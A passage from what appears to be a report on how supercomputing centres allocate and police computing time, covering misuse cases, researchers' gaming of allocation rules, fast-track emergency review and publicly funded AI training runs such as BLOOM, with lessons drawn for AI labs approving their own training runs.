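The bitcoin miner's centre needed to know what his jobs were doing. Oak Ridge already asks projects to list their software, and a centre could regularly compare such lists with the programs running on its machine. Mining software would stand out, because hardly any scientific project has a reason to run it. A PI who checked each person's usage might also have questioned more than $150,000 of computing, unless the miner was the PI. NSF OIG's published memo does not identify him or show whether he was the PI.

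An unapproved training run at an AI lab would be harder to spot by this method, because it would probably use the same software as the approved runs and many busy chips would look normal. The lab would also have to check the run's data and settings.

#### An insider

Administrators can get around most of these controls. OLCF warns users that employees and vendor staff with full administrator rights can see all data on its systems and log in as other users. A job started this way could appear under a scientist's name and project.

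One remedy is to have someone other than the administrators compare the computers' activity with the records of what each project was charged. If a group of nodes is busy all night and no project has been charged for them, that person should investigate. A lab's approval system would need the same protection, because an administrator who could edit the approval records could approve a run alone. Any change to those records should require a second person, and the log of changes should go to a team that the administrators cannot overrule.

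#### A stolen login

The clearest improvement against outsiders is the kind of token that most Oak Ridge users already have, which generates one-time codes. A stolen password works until somebody changes it, but a one-time code is useless soon after the user enters it. ARCHER's new requirement of a key and a password was a smaller improvement, because a thief who obtained both could reuse them.

Tokens protect only the login, so a thief who got past it would look like an approved user. The centre would then depend on the same monitoring that caught the bitcoin miner. His case began as a suspected stolen login but turned out to be something else, which suggests that a centre should investigate unusual activity before deciding what kind of misuse it is.

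#### How quickly somebody has to notice

Detection times varied widely. One centre caught the bitcoin miner after a weekend of odd activity, CSIRO's contractor was under investigation within about two months of starting work, and the intruders at CERN's partner site continued for months. The main loss in each case was computing time, so closing the accounts stopped the damage.

If an unapproved training run had already produced a working model, closing the account would not remove any copies somebody had made. The lab would have to notice the run before it finished, and a run may last only weeks. A quarterly report like the ones Oak Ridge and Argonne require could arrive after the model was finished, so the lab would need to compare its running jobs with its approvals every day.

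## UK research computing: the cost of review and the gaming of requests

Mining bitcoin on a public supercomputer breaks the centre's rules, but researchers can also game the allocation system within the rules, for example by requesting more time than they need because they expect a cut. This distorts the information that allocation committees and schedulers rely on, though it does not threaten the centre's security.

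*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) looked at how UK centres allocate computing time and how users respond. An economist at Queen Mary University of London led the team, which reported in July 2026 to a publicly funded network planning how to link the country's separately run machines.

### How the study was done

Between February and June 2026 the team interviewed people at seven organisations. Five run or allocate computing services: Queen Mary's own cluster, the IRIS service for physics experiments, the environmental data centre JASMIN, the DiRAC service for theoretical physicists, and EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh. The other two, a national funding programme and a government department, make policy. The team treated a claim as robust only if it came up at organisations with different incentives.

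The survey is much weaker evidence. It had 16 questions and drew ten responses, six from people who run or support computing services and four from funders, policymakers and institutions. It mostly shows what staff think users do, and Zachariadis and colleagues call its results exploratory.

The team also asked UK operators for anonymised job records, but none could release any on workable terms in time. Its simulations instead use a public record of about 20.9 million jobs on three American academic systems, mainly those on Purdue University's Anvil between June 2022 and May 2023. Anvil had so much spare capacity that every scheduling rule the team tried on the real jobs left the simulated machine about 25 percent busy. To create a shortage, the team generated artificial jobs that resembled the real ones and packed them more tightly. Each result comes from a single simulated period, so the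 figures are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size.

### What a DiRAC round costs

DiRAC has machines at Cambridge, Leicester, Edinburgh and Durham for UK researchers in particle physics, nuclear physics, astronomy and cosmology. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) runs DiRAC's annual competition. STFC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder.

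The latest round closed on 17 September 2026, six and a half months before its projects start on 1 April 2027. In the spring before the deadline, staff start working out how much time each machine will have, according to Johnson's *Supporting science with HPC*. After the deadline, computing specialists review the technical case. Three panel members read each proposal for its science, reviews are due in early November, and the panels meet in December or January, according to Basden's *Optimising RAC and system usage*, a set of slides for DiRAC's users.

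Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that manual review, not hardware, limits how far this system can grow. Operators told them that allocation reviews take roughly 60 to 100 person-hours and DiRAC assesses about 67 applications per round. They describe the process as "double jeopardy" because it judges scientific merit and the need for computing separately.

They do not specify what the 60 to 100 hours cover. If the hours cover a whole DiRAC round, and three panel members and one specialist read each application, each reading takes 13 to 22 minutes, which is very quick for a proposal with up to 14 pages of science. If they cover a single application, a round takes 4,000 to 6,700 hours, or up to about four years of one person's work. The true figure for DiRAC is probably in between.

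Each member of DiRAC's allocation committee reads an estimated 17 applications, compared with about four per reviewer at INCITE. DiRAC's *Getting Access* lists 12 members in two sub-panels, who share 67 applications with three readers each. UKRI's 2025 advertisement for a panel member, *DiRAC Resource Allocation Committee*, offered £170 a day for up to two meetings a year over a three-year term.

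Hardware still limits how much research DiRAC can support, although review limits how many requests it can handle and how quickly. According to Basden, researchers in the previous round requested 2.35 times the conventional processor time available for the first year, so DiRAC would have to refuse more than half of the requested time however quickly the panels worked. Adding reviewers might not shorten the wait much, because the panels finish by January and projects start together in April.

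Small requests avoid most of this. A researcher can apply at any time for a "Seedcorn" award of up to 100,000 processor-hours or 1,000 GPU-hours. The form takes about 15 minutes, and DiRAC aims to decide within a week. UKRI's *Computing resources on the STFC DiRAC HPC facility (RAC19)*, the call for the latest round, limits full proposals to between three and 14 pages, with larger requests allowed more.

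DiRAC's final score gives 80 percent of the weight to the panel's judgement and 20 percent to the technical assessment. If reviewers mark both parts out of ten, a proposal with 9 for science and 4 for technical quality scores 8.0, the same as one with 7.5 and 10. Despite the phrase "double jeopardy", a weak technical case lowers a proposal's ranking but does not automatically rule it out. INCITE avoids offsetting one score against the other in this way because it does not add its two reviews together.

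### Credits that expire every quarter

Successful DiRAC projects receive their time in quarterly portions and cannot carry unused time into the next quarter. The quarters begin on the first day of April, July, October and January, according to UKRI's guidance for applicants, *DiRAC Resource Allocation Committee Facility Time Opportunity (RAC19)* (2026). The US centres usually take back only part of a project's unused time, on a few dates each year.

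DiRAC also checks each project's use at the end of every quarter. If a project has used less than 80 percent of its allocation, or less than 50 percent for a small project, Basden emails the PI to ask why. If this happens two quarters in a row without a valid reason, the case goes to the allocation committee. Valid reasons include technical faults, illness, bereavement and caring responsibilities.

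Underuse can affect later applications, because applicants must report what percentage of their allocations they used over the previous two years and explain any shortfall. If the reason is poor, the panel can lower the new proposal's score. The risk of a smaller award next time gives PIs a stronger incentive to avoid wasting compute time than the loss of hours they were not going to use.

A team can easily leave node-hours unused because it has too few people, rather than through carelessness. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2016), in *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing*, interviewed 15 people who used or supported the machines at NERSC. One scientist said he decided how many simulations to run each year by how long he needed to manage them and analyse the results, not by how long they took on the machine.

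In a trial on COSMA, DiRAC's Durham system, staff contacted PIs halfway through the quarter if their projects were on course to under-use their time, and offered to take some back without counting it against them. Most PIs ignored the offer and then under-used their allocation. A few returned time, and Basden considers the trial successful enough that other DiRAC systems may adopt it. The low response suggests that many PIs would rather keep time they might need than avoid having under-use counted against them.

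### Asking for more because cuts are expected

Applicants who expect a committee to cut their request have a reason to ask for more than they need. One scientist in the NERSC study, who had requested 62 million hours and received 50 million, told the interviewers, "We should have asked for 75 million hours." The same proportional cut would have reduced 75 million to about 60 million, close to what the project needed.

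Inflating a request works for one applicant, but it fails when everyone does it. Suppose four groups each need 10 million hours on a machine that has 20 million to give. In the first year they all request what they need, and the committee cuts every request by half. The next year three of the groups double their requests. If the committee halved them again, it would hand out 35 million hours, so it has to make a deeper cut.

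| Year | Requests (millions of hours) | Total requested | Share awarded | Awards (millions of hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four ask for 10 | 40 | 50% | 5 each |
| 2 | Three ask for 20, one asks for 10 | 70 | 29% | 5.7 for each of the three, 2.9 for the other |
| 3 | All four ask for 20 | 80 | 25% | 5 each |
| 4 | All four ask for 40 | 160 | 12.5% | 5 each |

In the second year the honest group loses more than 2 million hours to the other three. By the third year it has learned to double its request too, and each group is back to 5 million hours. Oversubscription, the ratio of time requested to time available, has risen from 2 to 4, although the groups' needs have not changed. A funder might conclude that demand had doubled. DiRAC's ratio of 2.35 could reflect real need, inflated requests or both.

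Equal percentage cuts lead to inflated requests because a larger request still gets a larger award, whatever the reasons for it. Several DiRAC rules make inflation harder. Applicants must list their sub-projects in order of priority, show how much time each one needs, and explain what a smaller award would do to the science. The committee can then remove a whole sub-project instead of cutting every request. To benefit from padding, a group would have to invent a sub-project that three readers accepted. The specialists also check whether the requested time is reasonable, for example whether a code that scales poorly would use fewer hours on fewer nodes. No application may ask for more than 80 percent of a machine's time in a year.

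The under-use rule also partly deters inflated requests. If a group that needs 10 million hours asks for 20 million and gets it all, it will probably use about half and have to explain the rest. But the rule only catches groups that receive more than they need. In the example, the groups that doubled their requests still received less than they needed, so they would have used every hour.

Applicants have less need to pad their requests if they trust the centre to give them more time during the year. Another scientist in the NERSC study asked for 15 million hours and received 12 million, but the centre kept raising the quota as the work progressed until it reached 15 million.

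Inflated requests would be more serious in an AI lab, where approvers would be judging a run partly by its size. Suppose a team asks for 20 million GPU-hours, expecting to get 10 million, and the approvers grant all 20 million. The team then has approval to train a much larger model than it had planned. A lab should therefore ask teams for the planned size of the model as well as the chip time, and approvers should specify both in the approval.

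### Padding the walltime

Users also overstate how long each job will run. Most schedulers stop a job when it reaches its requested walltime, so a user who requests too little can lose hours of work. One scientist in the NERSC study always requested an hour for low-resolution simulations that usually finished in about 20 minutes, because they had sometimes taken 45 when other users' jobs slowed the shared file system. According to an earlier analysis that Chen and colleagues cite, 60 percent of jobs at NERSC needed only half of the walltime requested for them.

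Requesting more time than a job needs can also harm other users. The scheduler cannot backfill a two-hour gap with a job that requests three hours, even if the job would finish in one. The nodes may stay idle, and the job waits longer than necessary.

Zachariadis and colleagues treat the request as a form of insurance that the user buys by waiting longer. They express the benefit a user can expect from a job like this:

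Expected utility = E[V − κ × W − h(l′, l, H)]

V is the value of the finished job to the user. W is the time the job waits in the queue, and κ (kappa) is the value the user loses for each hour of waiting. The requested walltime is l′ and the actual running time is l. The function h is any penalty the centre imposes, which can depend on the difference between l′ and l and on H, the user's record of past use. E is the average over the job's possible running times, because the user does not know l in advance.

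A longer request raises W, and it raises h if the centre penalises padding. It also makes the scheduler less likely to kill the job. A killed job leaves the user without V, and in one version of the model it is worth zero.

For example, suppose a job is worth 100 points to a user, who loses 10 points for each hour of waiting. The job takes 25 minutes nine times out of ten and 55 minutes otherwise. A half-hour request waits one hour in the queue, a one-hour request waits an hour and a half, and there is no penalty for requesting too much time. With the half-hour request, the user gets 90 points nine times out of ten and nothing when the job runs over. That averages 81 points. The one-hour request always succeeds and earns 85, so the user requests the full hour.

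Now suppose the centre deducts 12 points for every hour requested but not used. The one-hour request leaves an average of 32 minutes unused and falls to 78.6 points. The half-hour request falls only to 80.1, so the user switches to it. The penalty reduces over-requesting, but one job in ten now runs out of time before it finishes, and the time it used is wasted. A centre might therefore prefer another rule that Zachariadis and colleagues describe, in which the scheduler interrupts a job that overruns and puts it back in the queue with a delay. This makes a short request less risky for the user, provided the program can save its progress.

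Zachariadis and colleagues argue that charging for reserved resources rewards padding. NERSC charges only for the hours a job runs, so its charge neither rewards nor discourages padding walltime requests, and h is zero.

#### What the simulation of running times found

The third experiment in *FAIR-Compute* shows how one user's running times affect everyone else's waits. The team simulated a crowded period with 7,000 jobs on a machine with 38,400 processor cores, then shortened 20 percent of the jobs and repeated the simulation.

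| Schedule | Average wait before (minutes) | Average wait after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler that reorders the queue as jobs finish | 222.0 | 194.6 |
| Same scheduler, but keeping the original order of jobs | Not applicable | 172.8 |
| Benchmark that knows every job in advance | 89.5 | 65.6 |

Shortening a fifth of the jobs cut the average wait by 27 minutes. Many unchanged jobs also started earlier or later than before, because the scheduler reordered the queue as space became free. When the simulation kept the original order, the average wait fell by 49 minutes, so reordering removed more than 40 percent of the possible gain. Weighted flow time, the total time from submission to completion with some jobs counted more heavily, fell from about 3.85 million to 3.42 million.

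Zachariadis and colleagues state that their simulations do not test the strategic part of their model. The team made the jobs themselves shorter and did not have users choose what walltime to request, respond to penalties or react to one another. The formula above therefore remains a theory of why people pad their requests. The experiment supports the narrower claim that changing some jobs' running times affects the waits of people who did nothing different.

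#### Evidence from other job records

Larger job records confirm that padding is common outside the UK. *SafeWall* (2026) uses six and a half years of jobs from Theta, an earlier Argonne supercomputer, where users also requested more walltime than their jobs needed. Its method predicts each job's running time and adds a safety margin based on the user.

*Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) tested a similar idea on about 24 million jobs from Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and 11 million from Eagle, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The recommended limits reduced the gap between requested and actual running time by about 20 to 26 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of jobs would have been stopped at the limit.

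Even with millions of past jobs to learn from, a cautious system left about three quarters of the gap in place. This suggests much of the padding is a reasonable response to uncertainty, though users could probably trim some of it. On Fugaku, the 1 percent could mean up to 240,000 stopped jobs, and a user who lost a long calculation that way might not trust the next recommendation.

### Splitting one project into several

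A group may split its work into several requests because small requests get lighter review. ACCESS blocks this mainly by allowing one project per grant. DiRAC's page limits give groups no reason to split. A group that needs 60 million processor-hours can submit one proposal of up to nine pages. If it submits four proposals for 15 million hours each, the limit is five pages per proposal, so the group may have to write 20 pages, and the panel has to do 12 readings instead of three.

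A group might still split its work into four requests, so that one harsh reader could block only a quarter of it. The under-use rule adds another reason to split, because small projects have to use only half of their time to avoid an email, while large ones have to use 80 percent. Basden does not define a small project, so it is hard to judge how much a group could gain from the lower threshold.

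UKRI advises researchers to split work on unrelated themes because very large proposals tend to give too little detail and get weaker reviews, so DiRAC cannot simply forbid separate proposals. The rules depend on whether the science is distinct, much as INCITE's reviewers ask how the runs in an ensemble depend on one another. An applicant with an active award must either let a new award replace it or show that the new science is materially different. If the explanation is unconvincing, the panel can lower the score or cut the request. When several proposals have overlapping goals, the committee may invite the applicants to merge them. A group cannot use Seedcorn awards to top up an existing project.

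Users also split individual jobs. Short, small jobs fit into gaps in the schedule, and respondents to the *FAIR-Compute* survey described users who shape their submissions to suit those gaps. This often helps the centre, but it becomes a problem when users do it to stay below a per-job limit.

### Running jobs to use up time

A project loses nothing by using time that is about to expire. Suppose a DiRAC group has 2 million processor-hours for April to June and has used 1.5 million by the last week of June. The remaining 500,000 will expire on 1 July. The group has used 75 percent of its time, so it will also get an email from Basden unless it uses at least another 100,000 hours. It can use them on any job, even one whose results nobody wants.

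Basden proposed a DiRAC trial that would automatically carry half of any unused time into the next quarter, to avoid an end-of-quarter rush and "needless jobs". In the example, the group would keep 250,000 hours if it ran nothing more. Each hour it spent on a needless job would reduce its time for useful work in the next quarter by half an hour. The guidance from July 2026 still rules out carrying time over, so DiRAC had not made the change a general rule by then.

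Half the time would still be lost, and the group would still want to reach 80 percent. Carry-over would work better if DiRAC also stopped counting the saved hours as under-use, as it did for time that PIs returned in the COSMA trial.

LCRC's *Allocation Expiration Policy*, which covers clusters at Argonne that are separate from its leadership machines, also removes all remaining project time every quarter. NREL's method is gentler. Like NERSC, it compares each project's use with its plan. NREL's *Resource Allocation Reductions* (2025) describes a project with 100,000 units for the year that plans to use 10,000 in the first quarter and 30,000 in each of the next two. It uses 9,000, 20,000 and 25,000, which is close enough to the plan that it keeps all 46,000 remaining units for the last quarter. Another project with the same total loses far more because its use is further from its plan. Applicants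 choose the pattern when they apply, so a team that expects a slow start does not have to run unnecessary jobs early in the year to keep its time.

Published measurements of the rush are hard to find. Basden describes what staff see on DiRAC's machines but does not count needless jobs. NERSC's 2024 figures show that many projects were still behind schedule in October, but do not cover what those projects ran afterwards. Job records can show that a project's use jumped in the last week of a quarter, but not whether the jobs were needed.

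An AI lab that took back unused chip time every quarter would probably create the same rush. Teams would start filler runs to protect their budgets, which would give the people who compare running jobs with approvals more runs to check when they were busiest. It would be safer to let approvals expire without penalising teams for unused time.

### Busy machines and useful work

DiRAC's usage check, like most accounting at these centres, measures occupancy (the share of a machine that jobs have reserved) rather than utilisation (the share that is computing). If a job holds 100 nodes for ten hours but keeps its processors busy only 30 percent of the time, it counts as 1,000 node-hours of use, although it did the equivalent of 300 node-hours of computing. A team trying to reach its 80 percent usage target by the end of the quarter has no reason to fix the program, because the idle node-hours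 count too.

Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that all the UK's linked machines report utilisation divided by occupancy, which is 0.3 in this example. Interactive sessions are likely to have low ratios, because researchers need the session to stay open while they think. At JASMIN, storage is scarcer than processors, so the team would also have it report how well projects use their disk space.

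The ratio would not identify needless jobs, which can keep every processor busy, or show whether a well-run job produced anything of value. One director told the team that the amount of science from an allocation is "poorly correlated" with the units used. The team therefore wants at least one measure of results alongside the ratio but doesn't specify which, and the operators it interviewed were still asking how to define productive use.

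The second part of the third experiment shows that a busier machine can produce less scientific value. Each of 500 simulated jobs had a deadline and a scientific value, with 2,388 units in total. A benchmark scheduler given every job in advance finished them all on time. Ordinary scheduling rules finished about 340 on time and kept between 1,552 and 1,612 units, roughly two thirds of the value. Yet these rules kept the machine about 82 percent busy, compared with 61 percent for the benchmark, and their average wait was about half as long.

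The benchmark has an unfair advantage because it uses information about future submissions, which no real scheduler has. The experiment also gives only weak support for the team's proposal to test schedulers that consider scientific value, because one of the ordinary rules already prioritised jobs by value and finished 339 on time, two fewer than first come, first served. In practice, users would have to declare how urgent their work is. Zachariadis and colleagues expect them to exaggerate, as they do with walltime, so they suggest a pilot first.

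Their highest priority is for every linked machine to record what each job requested and used, along with an anonymised reason whenever a centre refuses a request. They estimate this would take a year and cost about £140,000. The records would also provide the UK job data that the team could not get for its own simulations, including data from the crowded periods missing from Anvil's record.

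## Fast review for emergencies and for AI training

DiRAC's applicants wait more than six months between the deadline and the start of their projects. In March 2020, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, a group of American agencies, companies, universities and laboratories, started its first project two days after it received its first proposal. The consortium gave free supercomputer time to researchers working on the virus, and European centres opened a similar route that month. More recently, governments have begun to offer AI developers quick access to public machines. Each of these routes saves time by leaving out a different part of the ordinary review.

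### The COVID-19 Consortium

*The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), written by the group's leaders, describes how IBM and other supercomputing organisations began discussing a consortium on 11 and 12 March 2020. The White House science office backed the idea on 17 March, and the president announced the Consortium five days later. The founders were IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, two universities, five DOE laboratories, NSF and NASA, and together they offered more than 300 petaflops. Within several months the group had 43 members and over 600 petaflops. Japan contributed about 89 petaflops of its new Fugaku machine a year before it was due to open, according to the Consortium's website.

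The members had no time to negotiate contracts, so each agreed to a short statement of intent to provide computing for free, at its own risk and without liability to the others. XSEDE, whose software already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year, set up a submission and review process for the Consortium by 22 March, so the members did not have to build their own.

Proposals to the COVID-19 consortium could be no longer than two pages, compared with 15 for INCITE, according to MICDE's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a notice to University of Michigan researchers. Scientists from many organisations reviewed each proposal for merit. They looked for a benefit to public health and favoured projects that could produce results quickly, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020). A committee of the organisations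 that had lent machines then matched each approved project to a suitable one.

According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), the reviewers met every day at 11 a.m. and the matching committee decided on allocations that afternoon, so a team could be computing the next morning. A lab could copy this with little effort. If two or three approvers met at a fixed hour each day, most teams would have an answer within a day, and no approver would have to be on call.

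Successful applicants still had to complete the host centre's usual steps for new users, including any agreements. The Consortium's leaders expected this to be slow, but it typically took a day or two because staff at the centres gave these requests priority. Marsh's team would need 30 to 50 days for similar steps at Oak Ridge. The comparison is not exact, because some of the Consortium's users probably came from universities that had already signed agreements. But it suggests that much of the ordinary delay is time before anyone looks at the paperwork.

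The Consortium had received 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May. By October 2021 it had reviewed over 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a US government plan for future emergencies. It therefore accepted over half of the proposals it reviewed, compared with 41 percent of new INCITE proposals in 2025. The Consortium supported about 115 projects in total and stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022.

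Fast approval did not guarantee fast results. The projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021, but the leaders call their direct effect on the pandemic "mixed". Work on patients, which could have helped soonest, did worst. The leaders suggest that these teams had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily get patient data and had weak links to hospitals, problems that faster approval could not have solved.

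The leaders also regretted that they had no time to connect the members' machines to a single accounting system. They could approve a project in a day, but without such a system they could not easily see how much computing it used.

The leaders describe checks on a project's merit and its fit with the machines, but no separate check on whether its results could help someone cause harm. Some projects simulated how the virus enters human cells, and the Consortium supported only work that researchers could publish. Its reviewers may have considered misuse informally, but under time pressure reviewers can easily miss a question that is not on their list.

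#### What the US government wanted to keep

The National Science Foundation's slides, *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, include the advice "Don't reinvent process". The National Science and Technology Council agreed. Its plan proposes a National Strategic Computing Reserve of machines and experts that the government could call on in a crisis. Staff would be permanently ready to receive and review proposals, and agreements would be signed in advance. The plan also proposes at least one practice exercise a year and written criteria for starting and ending an emergency. A federal body separate from the office that runs the Reserve would approve the rules for activating it and allocating its time.

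The plan's estimated costs are $2 million a year for the office, another $2 million for software, and spare capacity worth 20 percent of an agency's spending on computing. The plan includes spare capacity because the Consortium borrowed computing time from other users. Its work delayed other science projects and added heavily to the workload of the centres' staff.

*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a discussion exercise held that August for 20 experts, mostly from government. The participants worked through two scenarios, a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They thought agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing machines fairly quickly, but that getting the legal authority to share them might take months or even require new legislation. They also noted that the Consortium had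 relied on volunteers and faded out as applications dwindled, whereas a permanent reserve would need a plan for closing down after each crisis.

The Reserve was not yet operating at the time of the exercise. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, now has a pilot office for it and lists a March 2025 workshop as the office's latest activity. The Consortium took less than two weeks to set up during a crisis, but its permanent successor was still a pilot years later. A lab that wants an emergency route for approving large jobs should therefore agree on it beforehand, including who can invoke it and when it ends.

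### Europe's fast track

PRACE (Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe), an association that shared time on the largest European supercomputers, had long planned a way to approve computing time in a crisis but had never used it. A small committee began work on 21 March 2020, and the first requests arrived a couple of days later. *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* (López, Del Debbio and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers finished within a few days and the computing centres then took about a week on average to allocate time. PRACE's ordinary competition took five months to give applicants an answer.

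The committee received 80 applications in four months, more than either of two recent ordinary rounds, which drew 57 and 59. To cope, it varied the number of reviewers, so some proposals had three and others had none. It also relaxed the technical standards. Ordinary applicants had to show that their code ran well on about 1,000 processor cores at once, but the committee judged these applicants' code case by case and sent some less prepared teams to smaller national machines.

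The committee was stricter about the science. Seventeen proposals were for searching databases for drugs that might block the virus. These searches usually produce many false hits, so it insisted on laboratory testing of the results and supported only six. It also looked out for "opportunistic science", meaning projects that used the pandemic as an easy way to get computing time, and redirected some of them to the ordinary competition.

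By December 2020 PRACE had reviewed 83 proposals and awarded 30 of them a total of more than 500 million processor-hours (HPCwire, 2020). Its acceptance rate of 36 percent was well below the Consortium's, which shows that a quick review can still be selective. The average award was about 17 million processor-hours, half the minimum of 35 million for an ordinary project.

To avoid duplication, the committee tried not to support several projects on the same topic. López and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the first proposal on a topic over a better one that arrived later. An ordinary competition avoids this problem because reviewers see all the proposals together.

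### EuroHPC's AI Factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, now offers AI developers fast review outside emergencies. Its AI Factories are centres built around machines suited to AI. Companies can apply for free computing there through three access modes. The table is based on EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

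| Access mode | Intended for | Size of award | How EuroHPC chooses | Promised timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and beginners | Small | Order of arrival | Access within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, for at most three months | Order of arrival | Approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI models or applications | Over 50,000 GPU-hours, for at most a year | Evaluation of each proposal | Two cut-off dates a month |

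For Playground requests, EuroHPC JU checks only eligibility and technical suitability. A Fast Lane award could keep about 23 GPUs running for three months. That would be enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but far too little to train a large language model.

A Large Scale award can be much bigger. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, reproduces an example in which a company requests the maximum of 4,644,864 GPU-hours on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5, enough to run about 530 GPUs for a year. The example has a monthly limit of 339,000 GPU-hours, so using the full amount would take almost 14 months. But the example gives 12 months, the longest an award can last, so one of the figures is probably out of date.

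Startups that win awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding programme, skip the evaluation and get priority, according to slides by EuroHPC JU (2025). ACCESS also relies on earlier reviews, and the same caution applies here, because the people who chose the startups were judging whether they deserved investment.

The industrial modes can use up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of computing time. Researchers and public bodies apply separately through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which has six cut-off dates in 2026, the last on 11 December. EuroHPC JU says every successful applicant must file a final report.

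#### A pass mark in place of a ranking

EuroHPC has also run a call for AI and data-intensive projects that kept expert review but dropped the ranking. Reviewers score each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. Proposals that pass get compute time in order of arrival until it runs out.

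Suppose a machine has 1 million GPU-hours to allocate, and three teams each ask for 400,000. The first to apply scores 10, the second 12 and the third a perfect 15. The first two receive their time, and the third cannot get all the time it asked for, even though it has the best proposal. Teams therefore have a reason to apply early with a proposal that is just good enough.

In return, applicants get a quick answer. EuroHPC JU promises access within a month of the cut-off date, although specialists and outside experts review every proposal. Reviewers can work separately, and no panel has to read everything before decisions are made.

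This design would suit a lab's approvals better than the allocation of scarce computing time, because permission does not depend on ranking projects against each other. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would also prevent high scores on other criteria from outweighing a safety objection.

#### The UK's version

The UK's AI Research Resource, whose main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, also reviews small requests lightly and holds competitive calls for larger ones. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so an award at EuroHPC's Fast Lane limit would occupy the whole machine for about nine hours. According to EuroHPC, UK researchers and companies can also apply for time on its older machines.

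### Applicants who review each other

EuroHPC saves reviewers' time by sorting requests by size. Astronomers have tried distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, handled 1,497 of its 1,735 proposals this way in Cycle 8, its 2021 round. Each proposal's team named a reviewer to rank ten other proposals, so the applicants did nearly 15,000 readings that would otherwise have fallen to panels. In a smaller trial, *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) found that reviewers took from 45 minutes for three proposals to six hours for eight. Their feedback was encouraging, but the sample probably favoured astronomers who already liked the idea. Applicants have little reason to mark down rivals when there are more than a thousand proposals, because harming ten of them hardly improves an applicant's own chances. A lab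 with five large training runs a year would lack that protection. Its teams would also know each other, and the greater danger might be that they approved each other's runs as a favour.

### Public machines that trained AI models

Most projects on these machines produce data and papers, but a training run produces a model that other people can use, sometimes for purposes its developers did not intend. Public bodies have approved several large training runs since 2021, so their decisions are the closest precedent for a lab deciding whether to approve its own runs.

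#### BLOOM on Jean Zay

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers organised by the AI company Hugging Face, trained it on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, between March and July 2022. The final run used 384 GPUs and about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Two French public bodies, the research organisation CNRS and the supercomputing agency GENCI, granted the computing time, worth an estimated €3 million.

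The case for the grant was scientific. Companies had built models of this size but had shared few details, and BigScience planned to publish its model, its methods and information about its data. To address the risks, the project wrote an ethical charter and released BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, such as spreading false information to hurt people. But these were the developers' own safeguards, and the grant does not seem to have depended on any test of the finished model. A licence is also a weak control once anyone can download the model.

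#### Apertus on Alps

In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an AI model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, the centre's main machine, as part of the Swiss AI Initiative, which began in 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours to share among many projects.

Because the computing time went to a programme, no outside panel had to compare Apertus with unrelated work in physics or climate science, which saved a good deal of review. But the supercomputing centre was helping to develop the model as well as operating the machine, so it had an interest in seeing the run go ahead. As with BLOOM, the developers did the checks themselves. They paid close attention to data protection, copyright and openness, and ran safety tests. A frontier lab's approvers would be in a similar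 position, since they would work for the company that wanted the run.

#### EuroHPC's competition

In June 2024, EuroHPC and the European Commission chose four winners from 94 applicants to the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition for European companies able to build a language model with at least 30 billion parameters. The winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours on two supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

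Expert evaluators selected about 4 percent of the applicants, which made the competition far more selective than INCITE. They chose projects for technical ability and benefit to Europe's AI industry. The winners had to publish their models under open licences for non-commercial use or publish their findings, but these terms do not address whether a model would be safe to publish. EuroHPC's later call for AI in science lists "ethical" AI among its priorities, which suggests that the subject matters to the funder, though a stated priority is much weaker than a requirement that can disqualify a project.

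#### INCITE's awards for 2026

INCITE gave a University of Michigan team 1 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026 to build foundation models of materials. Foundation models are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks, in this case probably predicting how different materials behave. Each Aurora node has six GPUs, so the award comes to 6 million GPU-hours, more than five times what BLOOM's final run used. The chips are different and the team will probably train many models, so the award doesn't imply a model five times as large. Stevens's award for language models in science is three times as large as the Michigan team's.

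The proposals went through INCITE's usual reviews of scientific merit and technical readiness, in which foundation models compete on the same terms as simulations. OLCF says these reviews take four months.

Some of these models could be sensitive. A University of Chicago team has 550,000 node-hours on Aurora and 90,000 on Polaris for a model that designs new proteins from instructions in ordinary language. Such a model could help develop medicines, and a more capable version might also help someone design a harmful protein. INCITE's rules keep information about biological weapons off the machines, but a team could train a protein model entirely on permitted data. Export-control reviewers might raise the issue for some projects, but OLCF describes no step in which reviewers assess what the trained model could do or who should have access to it.

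#### Why nobody asked about the model

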